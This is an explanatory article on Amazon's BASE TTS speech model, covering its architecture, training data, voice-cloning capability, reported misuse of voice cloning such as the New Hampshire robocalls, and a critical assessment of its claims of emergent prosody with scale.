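# Amazon's BASE TTS: a billion-parameter speech model, its claimed emergent abilities and the decision not to release it

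## Text-to-speech and voice cloning up to February 2024

BASE TTS is a text-to-speech (TTS) model from Amazon that turns written text into spoken audio. Łajszczak, Cámbara and colleagues presented it in *BASE TTS* (February 2024) as the largest TTS model yet. Its main part had 980 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network), and it was trained on about 100,000 hours of speech. The Amazon team reported that the model began to deliver difficult sentences naturally once it and its training data were large enough. They chose not to open-source it because it could copy a person's voice from a few seconds of audio. Both the result and the concern grew out of a change in speech synthesis that had begun about two years earlier.

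### The older pipeline and its limits

*A Survey on Neural Speech Synthesis* (Tan, Qin and colleagues, 2021) describes the field's aim as speech that is both intelligible and natural. Speech is intelligible if listeners can make out the words, but to sound natural it also needs the right prosody, meaning its pitch, stress, rhythm and pauses. "You're leaving" can be a statement or a question depending on pitch alone, so a synthesiser that pronounces every sound correctly can still convey the wrong meaning.

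*A Review of Differentiable Digital Signal Processing for Music & Speech Synthesis* (2023) traces work on speech synthesis back to the Vocoder, which Dudley introduced at Bell Telephone Laboratories in 1939. "Unit selection" systems appeared in the 1990s and built new sentences from a library of recorded fragments. Statistical models followed, and then neural networks such as WaveNet (2016), which generated the sound wave one sample at a time.

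By the late 2010s most builders had settled on three separate stages, an arrangement that Łajszczak and colleagues date to a 2017 system, Tacotron 2. First, a text front end writes out numbers and abbreviations in full and converts spelling into phonemes, the distinct sounds of a language. Next, a spectrogram generator predicts how much energy the speech should have at each frequency from moment to moment. Most of the expressiveness depends on this stage. The spectrogram lacks the timing of the waves (their phase), so a final component, the vocoder, infers it and produces a waveform that a loudspeaker can play. Later stages don't correct earlier mistakes, so if the front end takes "lead" for the metal when the sentence is about a dog's lead, the system will mispronounce the word.

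According to Amazon, the leading text-to-speech systems until 2022 were trained almost exclusively on a few hundred hours of recordings. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Neural Codec Language Models are Zero-Shot Text to Speech Synthesizers*, a Microsoft paper, gave a maximum of about 600 hours. They explained that the older pipeline needed clean studio recordings and produced worse speech when trained on audio from the internet. Betker (2023), in *Better speech synthesis through scaling*, added that companies wanted small, fast models that they could deploy widely, that very large transcribed collections of speech were not available, and that the usual network designs were hard to scale.

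A few hundred hours of speech can teach a network how English sounds, but it is much less clear that they can teach it what a sentence means, and prosody often depends on meaning. For example, a "toy factory" is a factory that makes toys when the stress is on "toy", and a miniature factory when the stress is on "factory". A question mark alone does not determine intonation, since "Are you coming?" usually ends on a rising pitch and "Where are you going?" usually on a falling one. Łajszczak and colleagues describe both compound nouns and questions as notoriously hard to render without accurate parsing and some grasp of the meaning.

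Text-to-speech systems handled emotion poorly. Developers usually tried to fix this by recording actors in a prescribed style, labeling the audio and the text, and training one component to predict the emotion and another to produce it in speech. This worked only for the recorded emotions, and people express far more than any such dataset covers. The systems also often missed obvious cues in the text, such as a character shouting or whispering.

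The training objective also led to flat delivery, which speech researchers call oversmoothing. A spectrogram generator learned to output a single set of continuous values as close as possible to the recording. Because a person can read most sentences well in several ways, the single output with the lowest expected error was somewhere near the average of those readings.

### Speech as next-token prediction

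Large language models had meanwhile shown how much a simple training objective could achieve with enough data. Such a model is typically an autoregressive Transformer, a neural network that produces a sequence one token at a time, predicting each from those before it. Because it assigns a probability to every possible next token, it can pick one good reading instead of blending several, as the older method did. Sound is harder to divide into tokens than text, because a raw recording holds more than ten thousand samples a second and each sample can take any of 65,536 values.

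Researchers solved this by first compressing speech into a small vocabulary of codes. EnCodec, the neural codec that Microsoft used, reduces 24,000 samples a second to 75 frames and describes each frame with eight codes, each drawn from a list of 1,024. The first code gives a rough version of the sound, and each later code corrects the error left by the earlier ones. Ten seconds of audio goes from 240,000 samples to a grid of 750 by 8 codes. A matching decoder turns the grid back into sound.

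In *AudioLM*, an early demonstration from Google, Borsos, Marinier and colleagues (2022) combined two sorts of token, one that captured the long-range structure of speech and one that preserved audio quality. They trained the model on untranscribed recordings, about 60,000 hours of English according to *Sparks of Large Audio Models* (2023). Given a short clip of speech, AudioLM continued it in plausible sentences and kept the speaker's voice and prosody, even for speakers absent from the training data. It had no text input, so users could not choose the words.

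Tortoise and VALL-E added that control. The Amazon researchers credit Tortoise, which James Betker released in 2022, as the first TTS model to predict speech tokens in this way; Microsoft's team claimed the same first for VALL-E, which they described in January 2023. Tortoise paired a language model in the style of GPT-2 with a diffusion decoder, a network that builds a spectrogram by gradually removing noise. VALL-E is the clearer illustration of the principle. Write $x$ for the phonemes of the text, $\tilde{c}$ for the tokens of a reference recording and $c_t$ for the new speech token at step $t$. The first of VALL-E's two networks then models

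$$p(c \mid x, \tilde{c}) = \prod_t p(c_t \mid c_{<t}, \tilde{c}, x),$$

which is the formula of an ordinary language model with some text and some sound placed in front. This network supplies the first code of every frame, and the second network fills in the other seven.

The method also worked with rough data, perhaps its greatest practical advantage. Wang and colleagues trained VALL-E on 60,000 hours of audiobooks from about 7,000 speakers, a hundred times the maximum they gave for older systems. The collection had no transcripts, so they produced them with a speech recogniser and accepted the errors.

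### Why voice cloning came with it

To imitate a new speaker with earlier systems, engineers either retrained the model on recordings of that person or built a separate network to summarise the voice, and quality dropped sharply for people outside the training data. A next-token model such as VALL-E needs neither. VALL-E was trained to continue recordings, and the voice in a recording rarely changes partway through. So when a user supplies three seconds of a stranger's speech with its transcript and appends the text to be spoken, the most likely continuation is in the same voice. Copying an unfamiliar voice from a single short clip is called one-shot cloning, though Microsoft's paper uses "zero-shot" because the model needs no retraining.

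Microsoft tested the effect of the reference clip by withholding it from the first network. The word error rate, the share of words that a speech recogniser gets wrong in the synthetic audio, stayed at 5.9%, but an automatic measure of speaker similarity fell from 0.585 to 0.236. The clip therefore helped the model match the speaker's voice without affecting how accurately it produced the words.

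Given a clip of a speaker, VALL-E scored 0.580 for similarity to that speaker's voice, against 0.337 for YourTTS, the best open competitor, and 0.754 for pairs of genuine recordings of the same person. Listeners rated likeness from 1 to 5, giving VALL-E 4.38 and real speech 4.5. Only six people gave these ratings, and the test used audiobook readings much like the training data. On recordings with more varied accents, VALL-E's rating fell to 3.81, against 4.29 for real speech. VALL-E also skipped or repeated words at times. The new speech often reproduced anger or an echo in the clip as well as the speaker's timbre.

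### The idea of emergent abilities

Treating speech as a language-modelling problem raised the question of whether larger speech models would behave like larger language models. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. The paper argues that such an ability therefore could not have been predicted by extending the trend from smaller models. Scores stay near the level of random guessing until models reach a critical scale, then rise well above that level.

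"Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" measured scale mainly in training operations, the arithmetic steps a computer performs to train a model. On a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication, OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero until about 2 × 10²² operations, then improved abruptly. Google's LaMDA improved abruptly at about 10²³. In another test, Word in Context, a model must decide whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Even the largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance, and its developers suspected that the network's design was the cause. Google's PaLM, which had the same general design, later scored above chance after 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations, so greater scale was enough without a new design.

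Łajszczak and colleagues summarized these results as a drastic jump between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations, though elsewhere their paper mistakenly gives the same figures as "tokens". The summary fits the examples above, but the threshold varies. Wei and colleagues list one ability, eight-digit addition with written intermediate steps, that appeared at about 9 × 10¹⁹ operations, and they note that better data can lower the scale at which an ability appears. Researchers still dispute whether emergence is a real property of models or an effect of how models are scored, as *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) records.

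Amazon hypothesized that prosody would follow the same pattern. A small speech model would read compound nouns, questions and emotional dialogue badly, but a sufficiently large one would begin to read them well without labels or special training for any of them. This is plausible because some knowledge of grammar and meaning helps in predicting where a speaker's pitch will rise, and a large model trained on a great deal of speech is more likely to acquire that knowledge.

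### Misuse and restraint before BASE TTS

Amazon had already seen how people react to a public demonstration of voice cloning. At its re:MARS conference in Las Vegas on 22 June 2022, Rohit Prasad, head scientist for the company's voice assistant Alexa, played a video in which a child asks whether Grandma can finish reading *The Wizard of Oz*. Alexa agrees in its usual voice, then continues the book in the grandmother's. Prasad presented this as a way to preserve memories of the dead. He said the system needed less than a minute of recording, whereas earlier methods took hours in a studio (The Washington Times, 2022). The system used voice conversion, which changes the voice of existing speech. Amazon gave no launch date.

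The response was largely hostile. In *Amazon's plan for Alexa to mimic anyone's voice raises fears*, Mellor (2022) reported predictions that criminals would call people's families in a cloned voice and ask for money. She also reported that Microsoft had limited which parts of its own business could use voice mimicry because it feared political deepfakes. Irina Raicu, an internet ethicist at Santa Clara University, worried about a "chilling effect" in which people might second-guess everything they said if an avatar could later reuse it.

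Some laboratories did not release their models. Wang and colleagues acknowledged that VALL-E could help someone impersonate a speaker or fool voice identification, and suggested building a detector for its output. In *How do we gain access to VALL-E?*, Barton (2023) asked on Microsoft's support forum how to subscribe, and a Microsoft moderator replied that it was a research project with no public access and no waiting list. In 2023 Meta announced Voicebox, which could imitate a voice from two seconds of audio, but withheld both model and code, citing the risk of misuse, as The Stack reported. Meta had given away much of its other AI work. Maginative's *Take a listen to Voicebox, Meta's new generative AI for speech* reported a word error rate of 1.9% for Voicebox and 5.9% for VALL-E.

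Microsoft and Meta kept the better systems out of circulation by refusing to release them, but voice cloning was still publicly available. Betker had published Tortoise's code together with its weights, the trained numbers that let anyone run and alter a model without its developer's involvement. YourTTS was open too.

Researchers were also starting to document misuse that had previously been predicted. *Not My Voice!* (2024), a study of harms from speech generators published in the same month as BASE TTS, drew on reported incidents. Sony AI's page on the study lists the five recurring patterns it found: clones of voice actors, consumer fraud, "swatting" (hoax emergency calls that send armed police to someone's door), imitations of the dead, and fake audio of politicians.

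On 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, voters there received a recorded call in what sounded like President Biden's voice. The call used one of his stock phrases, "What a bunch of malarkey", according to Swenson and Weissert (2024), in *'What a bunch of malarkey'*. It also told voters that "your vote makes a difference in November, not this Tuesday". The New Hampshire Department of Justice said in *Voter Suppression Robocall Complaint to Election Law Unit* (2024) that the voice appeared to be artificial and the caller ID appeared to be faked.

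On 6 February the New Hampshire Department of Justice's *Voter Suppression AI Robocall Investigation Update* (2024) traced the calls to Life Corporation, a company in Texas, and cited an estimate of 5,000 to 25,000 calls. Investigators could not confirm press reports that the recording came from software by ElevenLabs, a company that sells synthetic voices. (In May the state charged a man named Steven Kramer over the calls.)

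Two days after that update, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US telecommunications regulator, released a unanimous ruling, *Implications of Artificial Intelligence Technologies on Protecting Consumers from Unwanted Robocalls* (2024). It confirmed that an AI-generated voice counts as "artificial" under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991, so callers who use one need the recipient's prior consent, apart from emergencies and certain exemptions. In a separate statement, Commissioner Geoffrey Starks cited the New Hampshire calls and parents who had heard a kidnapping claim in their child's voice.

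In February 2024, the FCC placed robocalls with AI voices under the same restrictions as other artificial or prerecorded calls. Calls that meet those restrictions remain lawful, as the law firm Wiley pointed out in *FCC Extends Regulatory Reach Over AI* (2024), so the FCC (2024) overstated the change when it announced that it had made AI voices in robocalls "illegal". The ruling applies to whoever places the call and puts no duty on the developer of the voice model, so it left Amazon free to decide whether to release BASE TTS.

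## February 2024: how BASE TTS was built

BASE TTS has three parts, which Amazon trained one after another. A speech tokenizer turns recordings into discrete codes, called speechcodes, which are used to train the other two parts. SpeechGPT, which has 980 million parameters, predicts speechcodes from text and a reference clip. The speechcode decoder turns SpeechGPT's output into a waveform. A sentence from Amazon's test material, "Is it a bird, or is it a plane?", can serve as an example. An English speaker would normally raise the pitch on "bird" and lower it on "plane", but the spelling doesn't show this difference.

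### The training data

Łajszczak and colleagues downloaded about 100,000 hours of speech from the web as MP3 files. Over 90% of it is English, followed by German, Dutch and Spanish, with Spanish at about 2%. VALL-E had used 60,000 hours and its successor, VALL-E X, had used 70,000. The new dataset was therefore less than double the previous high, although the team, citing VALL-E, wrote that it was double. In the *Qwen3-TTS Technical Report* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen Team reported training on more than 5 million hours.

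The Amazon team call their recordings public domain but do not list the websites or collections they took them from. Outsiders therefore cannot check the audio's copyright status or whether the speakers knew it might be used to train a voice model.

Most of the recordings were made outside studios and contain noise. The team left the noise in to see whether the model could still produce clean speech. A speech recogniser cut the audio into pieces of up to 30 seconds and transcribed them. A program that detects pauses then split any sentence longer than 20 seconds. During training, the team rejoined sentences into segments of up to 40 seconds, so that the model learned from very short inputs as well as passages with some context.

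The speech recogniser systematically mispunctuated the automatic transcripts, putting commas where a writer would use colons or semicolons and hardly ever producing a bracket. A model trained on such transcripts has almost no examples of how a bracket should affect the sound, and Amazon's early models often produced audible glitches when the text contained one. To fix this, the team searched the internet for the original texts of the recordings and matched them to the transcripts sentence by sentence. They used the original wherever it was within a limited number of edits of the transcript and the two lengths differed by no more than a factor of three.

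This restored about half the text to its original form. Quotation marks rose by 300% and parentheses by 20,000%, and the frequent glitches stopped. The high match rate suggests that much of the speech was read aloud, though the paper gives no breakdown.

### Speechcodes

VALL-E's codes record nearly everything about a sound, including the speaker's timbre and background noise, so its networks have to predict all of that too. Łajszczak and colleagues wanted the codes to carry only the sounds of the language and the prosody, and the decoder to supply the voice and background. They adapted a method from *Enhancing the Stability of LLM-based Speech Generation Systems through Self-Supervised Representations* (Martín-Cortinas, Sáez-Trigueros and colleagues, 2024), another Amazon paper that shares two authors with theirs. Guo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Recent Advances in Discrete Speech Tokens*,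 count that method among the pioneering attempts to separate speaker from content.

The tokenizer starts from WavLM, a Microsoft model trained to fill in masked stretches of unlabelled speech recordings. WavLM produces one set of internal values for every 20 milliseconds of sound, and two branches process these values. The content branch matches each set to the nearest entry in a learned list of 256, called a codebook, and the number of that entry is the speechcode. The speaker branch condenses the whole recording into a single vector, the speaker embedding. A small network is trained to rebuild the recording's spectrogram from the codes and the embedding.

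Łajszczak and colleagues trained the tokenizer to minimise a sum of four penalties, in which the Greek letters set the weight of each:

$$L = R + \alpha Q + \beta C + \gamma D$$

The reconstruction term, $R$, measures how far the rebuilt spectrogram is from the real one. The commitment term, $Q$, keeps the content branch's values close to the codebook entries that replace them. The contrastive term, $C$, pulls together the embeddings of clips from the same speaker and pushes apart those of clips from different speakers.

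The cosine term, $D$, removes the speaker's identity from the codes. To compute it, the team ran the content branch's output through the network that extracts speaker embeddings and compared the result with the real embedding. If the two are similar, the content branch still holds traces of the voice. A "gradient reversal" step flips the sign of the training adjustment to the content branch, so the branch changes in ways that make the speaker harder to recognise instead of easier. The branch must still keep enough information for the reconstruction to work, so it tends to keep the words and how the speaker delivers them, which the speaker embedding cannot supply.

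Each code is one of 256 entries, so it takes 8 bits (2⁸ = 256). At 50 codes a second, BASE TTS represents speech with 400 bits a second, a fifteenth of what VALL-E uses.

| Codes | Codes per second | Bits per code | Bits per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| VALL-E (EnCodec) | 600 | 10 | 6,000 |
| Martín-Cortinas and colleagues | 200 | 9 | 1,800 |
| BASE TTS | 50 | 8 | 400 |
| Amazon's VQ-VAE baseline | 25 | 13 | 325 |

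English phonemes rarely last less than 20 milliseconds, so 50 codes a second are enough to tell one from the next even in fast speech. But the resulting sequences are still long, and a Transformer's memory use grows with the square of their length. The team shortened them with byte-pair encoding, which language models also use on text. It merges the most common pair of neighbouring codes into a new token and repeats until the vocabulary reaches a set size, here 8,192. Sequences became about 40% shorter, so 20 seconds of speech fell from 1,000 codes to about 600 tokens. Given the square relationship, that cuts memory use to about 36% of what it was. No information is lost, because each token can be converted back into the codes it replaced.

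Amazon's first attempt was the VQ-VAE in the table, a network that compresses a spectrogram into codes and rebuilds it, without WavLM or the penalty on speaker identity. The researchers could still hear the speaker in its codes. They compared complete systems built on each kind of code in MUSHRA tests, in which listeners rate several versions of the same clip from 0 to 100. For six English voices, the two systems scored almost the same, with 74.8 for VQ-VAE and 74.7 for WavLM. For four Spanish voices, the WavLM system scored higher, at 74.7 to 73.3.

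The Spanish advantage is small and comes from two of the four voices. The larger gain, from 68.5 to 72.4, was for a speaker absent from the training data. Łajszczak and colleagues suggest that the huge amount of English data made up for poorer codes, but there was too little Spanish data to do the same. They did not test this. The two sets of codes also differ in rate and codebook size, so the result does not show how much removing the speaker's identity helped.

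### SpeechGPT

To have the bird-and-plane sentence spoken, a user supplies the text and a clip of the voice to copy. A reference encoder condenses the clip's spectrogram into one vector of fixed size. SpeechGPT's input starts with that vector, followed by the text and then the speech tokens. The text is in ordinary spelling rather than phonemes. SpeechGPT predicts the speech tokens one at a time, about 75 if the sentence takes two and a half seconds to say. Once the sequence contains tokens for "bird" with a rising pitch, a falling pitch on "plane" should become more likely, because questions of this form usually rise and then fall.

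Write $x$ for the text tokens, $y$ for the speech tokens and $\phi$ for the network's parameters. SpeechGPT models

$$p(y, x) = \prod_{s=1}^{S} p(y_s \mid y_{<s}, x; \phi)\, \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(x_t \mid x_{<t}; \phi).$$

The first product, the probability of the speech given the text, has much the same form as VALL-E's formula. The second is the probability of the text itself. Amazon's formula omits the reference vector, which also influences the predictions. Training penalizes SpeechGPT for giving the actual next token a low probability.

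Amazon trained SpeechGPT to predict text as well as speech, even though the user always provides the text, so that it would retain information about the text that could guide its prosody. The team gave errors on text tokens a weight of only 0.01, against 1.0 for speech tokens, so speech dominated the training. They also started from random values instead of an existing text model, so anything SpeechGPT learned about English came from the transcripts of its recordings. At 150 words a minute, those would come to roughly 900 million words.

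The network follows the design of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, with 32 layers that operate on vectors of 1,536 numbers. Each layer has about 28 million parameters (12 × 1,536²), so the layers account for about 906 million of the model's 980 million. Amazon also trained two smaller versions to study the effect of scale.

### From tokens to sound

Amazon's first version turned tokens into sound as Tortoise does, with a diffusion decoder followed by a separate vocoder. It produced good audio but was slow, and had to process a whole passage before playing any of it. The speechcode decoder replaced both parts with one network of about 150 million parameters, made mostly of convolutions, which compute each stretch of output from a limited stretch of input. It adapts an earlier Amazon system that Abbas, Karlapati and colleagues described in *eCat* (2023).

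The speechcode decoder takes SpeechGPT's last hidden state as input, not speechcodes as its name suggests. This is the vector from which SpeechGPT computes its next prediction. It is a list of 1,536 numbers, so it can hold much finer detail about the sound than a speechcode, which is a single choice from 8,192 tokens. However, the decoder works only with the SpeechGPT it was trained on, so any change to SpeechGPT means training a new decoder. The authors list this as a problem for future work.

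The decoder needs only a few tokens to begin, so the first sound can arrive after about 100 milliseconds. Łajszczak and colleagues also generated 1,000 utterances of around 20 seconds each on a single Nvidia V100, a chip from 2017. An utterance took 69.1 seconds on average with the diffusion decoder and 17.8 seconds with the speechcode decoder. Generation with the speechcode decoder was therefore slightly faster than playback, which matters for live use because a slower system would start promptly and then stall.

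In MUSHRA tests on six voices, listeners preferred the faster decoder for four, by 0.9 to 1.9 points, and the difference for the other two was not statistically significant. The four included all three voices that were absent from the training data. The team concluded that a second powerful generative model on top of SpeechGPT was redundant.

Later work partly supports them. The *Qwen3-TTS Technical Report* describes two versions of the same size. The one with a light convolutional decoder delivers its first audio after 101 milliseconds, and the one with a diffusion decoder takes 150. The Qwen Team got diffusion to stream by running it on short blocks of tokens, so the long wait was a weakness of the Tortoise design, not of diffusion in general.

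### How the system copies a voice

BASE TTS uses the reference clip twice, giving SpeechGPT the vector from the reference encoder and the decoder a speaker embedding. Amazon intended SpeechGPT to determine the words, rhythm and intonation, and the decoder to add the speaker's timbre and the acoustics of the recording. Because the codes carry little of any particular voice, the decoder can in principle combine the same delivery with any speaker embedding, including one from a person whose voice it has never processed.

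The Amazon team did not disable either route to measure its contribution, but Martín-Cortinas and colleagues ran a similar test on their related model. When their language model received only text and the decoder alone received the speaker embedding, an automatic measure of similarity to the target speaker reached 0.897. Adding a reference vector to the language model raised it only to 0.909. A comparison model with ordinary EnCodec codes and no reference scored 0.681, barely above the 0.644 for random pairs of speakers. In a system of this design, the similarity to the target voice comes mostly from the decoder.

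The extra vector also raised their word error rate from 4.7% to 21.2%, but this is less worrying for BASE TTS because the two models were trained differently. Martín-Cortinas and colleagues took the reference clip from the same utterance that the model was learning to produce, so the vector could contain information about what came next. In use, the clip contains different words. For BASE TTS, Amazon chose a random other utterance by the same speaker, which encourages the network to take from the clip only what stays constant between recordings, such as accent and habitual pace.

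Łajszczak and colleagues write that their speaker embeddings use only "non-specific features that cannot be used for identification". That is difficult to reconcile with the contrastive training, which is meant to make embeddings of the same person alike and those of different people distinct. Martín-Cortinas and colleagues give a similar assurance about their own embeddings, but also write that the similarity between two embeddings can measure how alike two speakers are. Neither team reports testing whether the embeddings could identify someone.

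### Why it sometimes adds or drops words

BASE TTS occasionally produces speech that is not in the text, or stops before the text ends. Its developers call this an inherent problem of generating speech token by token. SpeechGPT has no built-in marker of its position in the text and must infer it from the tokens so far. In the example sentence, "is it a" occurs twice. If SpeechGPT confuses the two, it may repeat "bird" after the second and continue from there, or skip to "plane" after the first and finish early.

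One bad choice can then spoil what follows, because every later prediction depends on it. *Experience-Calibrated Contrastive Decoding for Mitigating Hallucinations in LM-Based Text-to-Speech* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compared a model's predictions with and without the text. Just before the first wrong word, the text had less influence on the chosen token than at comparable points where the speech was correct. When the researchers boosted the tokens that the text made more likely, error rates fell by up to 55.6% across four models, with no retraining.

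Token-by-token generation may not be the whole cause. In *Repetition, Not Length*, Borodin, Kudryavtsev and colleagues (2026) gave six models sentences that repeated a phrase at least six times, and sentences of the same length that did not. The models spoke 94.3% of the ordinary sentences exactly right, but only 18.2% of the repetitive ones. They also tested two models that do not generate speech token by token, and one failed in the same way.

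The BASE TTS paper acknowledges that Amazon's training data made the problem worse, because the automatic transcripts did not always match the audio. If a transcript omits a spoken word, the model learns that speech may contain words absent from the text, and if it includes a word the speaker skipped, the model learns to skip words. Restoring the original texts may have added some unspoken words to the transcripts where a reader departed from the page. The Qwen Team also blamed noisy data for invented speech in its model, and made such speech less frequent with a further round of training on cleaner recordings.

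A bad transcript can cause errors in current systems even after training. One mode of Qwen3-TTS needs a transcript of the reference clip. In *Beyond the Benchmark*, Baroudi, Labrak and colleagues (2026) replaced one word of that transcript, and the share of outputs they flagged for invented or repeated speech rose from 1.1% to 14.4%, reaching 65% when the transcript was only three words long. BASE TTS avoids this weakness because it takes the clip without a transcript, but it can still invent or repeat speech. Amazon's commercial speech service, Polly, has an emergency stop for this fault, according to AWS's *Generative voices*.

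## Did abilities emerge with scale? Amazon's tests and later ones

Łajszczak and colleagues trained two smaller versions of SpeechGPT alongside the full one to find out whether good prosody appears only above a certain scale. All three predicted the same kind of speechcodes and used the same decoder design.

| Version | Training speech | Parameters in SpeechGPT |
|---|---|---|
| BASE-small | 1,000 hours | 150 million |
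| BASE-medium | 10,000 hours | 400 million |
| BASE-large | 100,000 hours | 980 million |

### The test sentences

The team wrote 140 English sentences, 20 in each of seven categories: compound nouns, questions, emotions, foreign words, punctuation, syntax and paralinguistics. The emotion sentences are mostly short pieces of fiction whose narration states how a character feels. The foreign words include "qi" and "mise en place", and the punctuation sentences are full of symbols such as "@" and "#". The syntax sentences are easy to misread. In "The complex houses married and single soldiers and their families", the verb is "houses", and a reader who takes "complex houses" as a noun phrase will pause in the wrong place. Paralinguistics covers vocal sounds and effects that are not ordinary words, such as "phew" or a whisper.

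Amazon had not trained the model specifically for any of these. An expert linguist scored each result from 1 to 3, with separate criteria for each category. One paralinguistic sentence begins "'Shh, Lucy, shhh, we mustn't wake your baby brother,' Tom whispered". The result scores 1 if "shhh" is read like any other word, 2 if the sound is clearly distinct but unnatural, and 3 only if the delivery is natural, for example with "shhh" and the other whispered words voiceless (spoken without vibrating the vocal cords).

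The cue to whisper comes after the words it applies to. SpeechGPT receives the whole text before it generates speech, so it can use the cue, but only if it has learned from its training recordings that "whispered" applies to the quotation before it.

### What changed between the versions

BASE-small averaged less than 1.25 for emotions, paralinguistics and foreign words, so more than three-quarters of those scores were the minimum of 1. BASE-medium averaged at least 1.75 in all seven categories, a level BASE-small did not reach in any of them, and came close to the maximum for compound nouns. BASE-large did no better than BASE-medium on compound nouns. It improved on the other six categories, but by less than BASE-medium had improved on BASE-small.

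Emotions and paralinguistics remained the hardest categories, with even BASE-large averaging around 2.0. A model could get that average by half succeeding on every sentence, or by succeeding fully on half of them and failing on the rest. Łajszczak and colleagues favour the first explanation, saying that the model responds to the relevant keywords but with imperfect prosody.

Listeners also rated the three versions for naturalness on the test sentences, in two American voices. These are the mean MUSHRA scores, with 95% confidence intervals of between 0.5 and 0.7 points either side:

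| Voice | BASE-small | BASE-medium | BASE-large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Male | 61.5 | 70.5 | 72.2 |
| Female | 68.1 | 72.0 | 72.3 |

Moving from the small model to the medium one raised the score by 9.0 points for the male voice and 3.9 for the female voice. Moving from medium to large added 1.7 and 0.3 points, and the 0.3-point gain was not statistically significant. Amazon left out the high and low reference clips that normally fix the ends of a MUSHRA scale so that it could get more ratings of its own systems for the same budget. Readers can therefore use the scores to compare the versions with each other, but a score of 72 does not show how close BASE-large came to a human reader.

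### BASE TTS against other systems

The Amazon team compared the full model with Tortoise, YourTTS and Bark, an open model from the company Suno. Each system copied the voices of two American speakers from a 10-second clip of each. Neither speaker was in BASE TTS's training data. Listeners rated BASE TTS higher than Tortoise, by 73.7 to 68.8 for the man and 68.2 to 58.5 for the woman. In a separate test, BASE TTS scored 71.7 for the man and 67.8 for the woman, compared with 46.0 and 49.7 for Bark and 47.6 and 39.7 for YourTTS.

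Automatic measures on ten speakers, with 307 samples each, gave the same winner:

| | BASE TTS | Tortoise | Bark | YourTTS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word error rate (%) | 6.5 | 8.0 | 19.2 | 16.3 |
| Speaker similarity (%) | 92.7 | 90.3 | 91.7 | 90.1 |

The differences in similarity are small. The measurement may also slightly favor BASE TTS, because the program used for it relies on features from WavLM, the model Amazon built its tokenizer on. The figures are not comparable with the 0.580 Microsoft reported for VALL-E, which came from a different test.

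Amazon said BASE TTS set a new state of the art in naturalness, but its tests support that claim only against systems that anyone could download, which did not include VALL-E.

### Whether this was emergence

In the three-version experiment, more data and a larger model together improved prosody a great deal, but both grew at every step, so the results cannot show which was responsible. Training a 150-million-parameter model on 100,000 hours, or a 980-million-parameter model on 1,000, would have helped separate the two effects.

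Three versions are also too few to locate a threshold. The data show only that the improvement came somewhere between BASE-small and BASE-medium. The abstract puts the threshold at "10K+ hours and 500M+ parameters", but Amazon trained no 500-million-parameter version, and the conclusion gives 400 million, the actual size of BASE-medium. The results section describes a jump from 100 million to 500 million, so the abstract's figure is probably rounded.

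The shape of the curve is a more serious problem. Amazon would have needed several weak models to find a flat stretch like the one that preceded the jumps in language models, but it had only one weak model. Each of the two steps up in size multiplied the data by ten and the parameters by about two and a half, and ordinary diminishing returns would produce a large gain followed by a small one. The paper's list of contributions includes "monotonic improvement", which doesn't require a threshold.

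The comparison with language models is also loose on training computation. At about 30 tokens a second, 10,000 hours of speech is roughly 1.1 billion tokens. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter per token, so one pass through that data with BASE-medium's 400 million parameters takes about 3 × 10¹⁸ operations. Łajszczak and colleagues drew their analogy with a jump in language models' abilities between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations. BASE-medium would have needed thousands of passes to reach the bottom of that range. Thresholds differ widely between abilities, so this does not rule out emergence, but the language-model results are no reason to expect it where Amazon reported it.

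*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) raised the broader objection that a harsh or coarse measure can make steady progress look like a sudden jump. Suppose a model gets each digit of a five-digit answer right independently with probability $p$, and the test counts only fully correct answers. Its expected score is then $p^5$, which rises from 0.03 to 0.17 to 0.59 as $p$ climbs steadily from 0.5 to 0.7 to 0.9. When the researchers gave partial credit for arithmetic answers from GPT-3 models, the sudden jumps became smooth curves.

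This applies to Amazon's linguistic test, though less strongly than to all-or-nothing arithmetic, because the linguist could award a 2 and the team averaged scores over 20 sentences. Each boundary between scores is still a threshold. As a model grows, its "shhh" might gradually become longer and breathier but still score 1 until the linguist hears a distinct sound. Because the lowest score is 1, a model that narrowly misses a 2 gets the same score as one that fails completely.

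The best defense of Amazon's claim is that ratings on the much finer MUSHRA scale also rose most between BASE-small and BASE-medium, so the coarse scale did not create the gap between those two versions. A threshold can also matter in practice, since an audiobook listener notices whether a character whispers. But BASE-small's scores of 61.5 and 68.1 are well above the bottom of the MUSHRA scale, and the female voice gained less than four points. These results look like an improvement in an ability that BASE-small already had in part.

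During training, Amazon tracked how well each model predicted the speechcodes of about 50 hours of recordings it had not trained on, and used this to decide when to stop. The paper does not report this smoother measure for the three versions, which would have helped to show whether prediction improved gradually while the linguist's scores jumped.

### Later experiments on scale

In *EMILIA*, He, Shang and colleagues (2025) varied the amount of training data while keeping model size fixed. They trained two speech models of different designs, each with roughly 0.5 to 1 billion parameters, on 5,000, 10,000, 46,000, 100,000 and 134,000 hours of English. On audiobook-style test material, the word error rate of the model that predicts tokens in sequence fell from 5.2% to 4.2%. The other model's speaker similarity rose from 0.418 to 0.606. Gains were fastest between 5,000 and 10,000 hours, slowed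 after 46,000 hours and levelled off at around 100,000 hours.

That pattern resembles Amazon's listening scores and shows that data alone can produce diminishing returns. It is less informative about prosody. The nearest measure He and colleagues used compares the emotional features of generated and real speech across a whole test set, so it would not reveal whether a model had misread a compound noun. Their smallest dataset was also five times the size of BASE-small's, so they would have missed an abrupt change below 5,000 hours.

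Ye, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Llasa*, varied model size and the amount of training data separately, whereas Amazon had changed both together. They trained models of 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters on the same 250,000 hours of speech, and also trained the 1-billion model on 80,000 and 160,000 hours. They used Amazon's seven categories for English and added seven for Chinese, including classical poetry and tongue twisters. They reported that larger models and more data both improved naturalness and the handling of complex prosody.

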